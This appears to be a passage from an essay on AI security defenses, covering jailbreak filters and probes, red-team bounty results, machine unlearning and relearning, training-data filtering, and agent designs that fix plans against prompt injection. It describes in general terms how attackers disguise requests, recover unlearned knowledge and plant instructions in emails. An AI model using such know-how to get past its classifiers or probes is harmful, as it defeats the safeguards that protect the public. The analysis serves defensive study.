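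Defending against a known attack takes little computing power. Finding a new one takes much more, though the attacker needs only one that works. In the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side. Tseng and colleagues stress that most attackers needed between 5 and 26 percent of the computing power that went into the program they beat, but most of that total must have gone into learning Go in the first place, so the percentages understate how much computing power attacking takes relative to defending.

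The three defenses changed the network or its training rather than filtering inputs, but the distinction between known and adaptive attacks applies to filters too. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks adapted to the defense get past defenses against both jailbreaks (prompts that make a model give answers its developer wanted withheld) and prompt injection.

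### The best filters so far

The strongest evidence for filters comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one for prompts and one for answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The filters added 23 percent to the computation needed to run the model and blocked 0.38 percent of real traffic.

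*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this arrangement. Some prompts looked harmless until the model put their pieces together, and some answers looked harmless when read without the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted both kinds of weakness. To address them, the new system uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing.

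Disguising a request makes the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2 percent correctly. Under two such disguises, its accuracy fell to 49 percent and 32.3 percent. The proof about coded answers assumes that the model applies every code without mistakes, and Claude Opus 4 evidently doesn't. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

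The exchange classifier required a lot of computation, so the final system runs a lighter check first. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations. If the score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5 percent of traffic reaches this second stage.

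The probe also falls outside the assumptions of Ball and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes a filter that is weaker than the model and has no access to its internals, whereas the probe reads the model's activations. If the model has decoded a disguised request, those activations may show it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good probe, though that doesn't guarantee that a given probe is good.

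To test each system, Anthropic paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. A strategy that worked on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
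|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four strategies got answers to all eight questions from the first system, and their inventors reported spending 27 hours on average. One strategy did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody found one that got all eight answers from the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

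The reduction in compute is beyond doubt, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, we would expect 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If attempts succeed independently, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between tests.

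A footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives a further reason for caution. Nobody in the paid program found a strategy that got all eight questions answered against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program did find such strategies, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record may partly reflect who tried to break it.

Even so, this is a much better record than that of the n8n sandbox or the Go programs. One likely reason is that the filters cover a narrow subject that few people have reason to ask about. The final system would have refused about one request in 2,000, so Millière's conflict between safety and usefulness looks mild for this subject. It would be more severe for a filter against malicious code, for example, because ordinary programmers ask for much of what an attacker wants.

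### Making a network forget

Filters leave the dangerous ability in the weights. Machine unlearning tries to remove it from the trained network. *Position* (2026) sets a strict standard for success, that the resulting network should be practically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data.

Suppose a model learned to explain both medicines and poisons from the same textbooks, and its developer wants it to forget those textbooks. A model retrained without them would be worse at explaining both, so by this standard a model that has truly forgotten them must be too. If a method preserves the knowledge of medicines that came from those books, *Position* classes it as suppression or editing, even if it is useful.

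Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers usually adjust the existing weights. A common method does the opposite of ordinary training, changing the weights to increase the model's error on the unwanted text. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that such methods often hide knowledge without erasing it. The usual evidence is that a little more training, even on something unrelated, brings the knowledge back.

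*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) contains a clear example. The researchers made a model forget a set of news articles, but this also damaged its general ability to answer questions. To repair the damage, they trained it on ordinary instructions and answers, which were unlikely to overlap with the articles:

| Test | After unlearning | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
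| Questions about the forgotten articles | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Questions about articles it was meant to remember | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a standard test) | 33.2 | 40.8 |
| Repeating the forgotten articles word for word | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The model's score rose by 17.9 points on the forgotten articles but by only 2.2 on the articles it was meant to remember. A general improvement at answering questions is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gain, and much of the forgotten knowledge was probably still in the weights. The model's ability to recite the forgotten articles hardly recovered, so the unlearning may have worked better on exact wording than on facts.

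A fairer test gives the same extra training to the unlearned model and to a model that never saw the unwanted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this comparison. Ideally, neither model would recover the forgotten content, but the unlearned one tends to.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies how this happens in networks that learn logical clauses. The researchers erased one clause, trained the network on others, and compared how each step changed the weights. Nearly all the change from the later training ran along the same line as the erasure, which means the training had largely undone the erasure rather than restoring the clause by moving the weights in a new direction.

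Some tests detect knowledge that the model doesn't have. An attacker with access to a model's internals can feed it arbitrary vectors in place of words and adjust them until the model gives the forgotten answer. *SoK* warns that such vectors can make a model produce facts it has never seen, because the vectors carry the information. The same problem arose with the picture frame that made an image classifier read digits.

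Recovery through extra training matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, and for services that let customers train a model further. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out both risks, and adds that methods designed to resist tampering have so far substantially reduced efficiency, stability or performance on harmless tasks. Someone who can only send prompts can't retrain the model, but if Millière is right, a long prompt might have some of the same effect.

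### Keeping knowledge out

An alternative to blocking inputs is never to teach the model the dangerous material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) treats a model that never learned an unwanted ability as the gold standard for removal. As its title indicates, the paper proposes following unlearning with distillation, in which one network learns by imitating another's outputs.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) claims that removing dangerous documents from the data before training gives downloadable models safeguards that resist tampering. There is good reason to expect this, because a little unrelated training can bring back only knowledge that is still in the weights. To teach the model what was left out, an attacker would already need to have the missing material.

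Filtering training data also blocks inputs, but under much better conditions. The developer can take as long as needed on each document, and users can't keep sending new attempts to see which ones get through. However, the filter must sort an enormous collection of text correctly. The model learns from any documents the filter misses, and it loses harmless knowledge too if the filter removes too many. A capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from what remains.

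Filtering the training data can't stop the model from using dangerous information that later appears in a prompt or search result. A developer who discovers a new danger after training would have to retrain the model. Filtering also does nothing to prevent prompt injection, because that attack exploits the model's general ability to follow instructions, which the developer wants to keep.

### Letting the model be fooled

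David C recommends assuming that prompt injection attacks will sometimes succeed, and limiting what a deceived model can do with ordinary code that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. He passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the people whose text it is reading. If strangers can send it email, it shouldn't be able to use tools that the developer wouldn't let a stranger use.

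He names a 2025 paper on CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which shares some authors with that paper, describes several such designs and their common principle. Once an agent (a language model that can take actions) has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

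One way to apply the principle is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send the latest invoice to the accountant:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, which is to find the newest invoice, take the attachment and send it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
2. A second model reads the emails. It has no tools and can only report which message contains the invoice.
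3. Ordinary code carries out the plan.

An email containing hidden instructions might fool the second model, but that model can't send anything, and the recipient is already fixed. The price is that the assistant can no longer do some of the things people want from it:

| Request | Can the assistant fix its actions in advance? |
|---|---|
| Summarize today's messages | Yes, it only has to read them and report to the user |
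| Send the latest invoice to my accountant | Yes |
| Do whatever my manager's email asks | No, because the actions depend on the email |

The last request requires the assistant to treat an email as instructions, which the protection is meant to prevent, so the task goes unfinished. The number of unfinished tasks depends on how many requests resemble the third row. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* accepts this loss, on the view that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. It recommends specialized agents for tasks that can be done within the limits.

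Like control-flow integrity, a fixed plan doesn't stop data-only attacks. Someone could email a forged invoice, and the assistant would send it to the accountant as planned. A summary of a dishonest message may also mislead the user without triggering any action.

### Does one defense ever suffice?

Nobody has proved that every defense must fail. The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every model or every code, and the failures in Go and unlearning were failures of particular defenses. Like the n8n escapes, these failures are good reason to distrust a new defense that has faced only old attacks, but they don't prove that it will fail. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

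Removing a capability is sometimes enough on its own. A model that has no way to send email can't leak a document by email, whatever its prompt contains. n8n made this kind of repair when it removed the unnecessary second pass. The claim that blocking any single route isn't enough is therefore much stronger for defenses that try to recognize bad inputs than for those that limit what such inputs can cause.

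When developers rely on filters to recognize attacks, combining filters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one attack in 10,000. If they miss the same attacks, the pair will still miss one in 100.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. But the recorded attackers hadn't been targeting this combination, and an attacker who can try prompts against both will look for ones that both miss.
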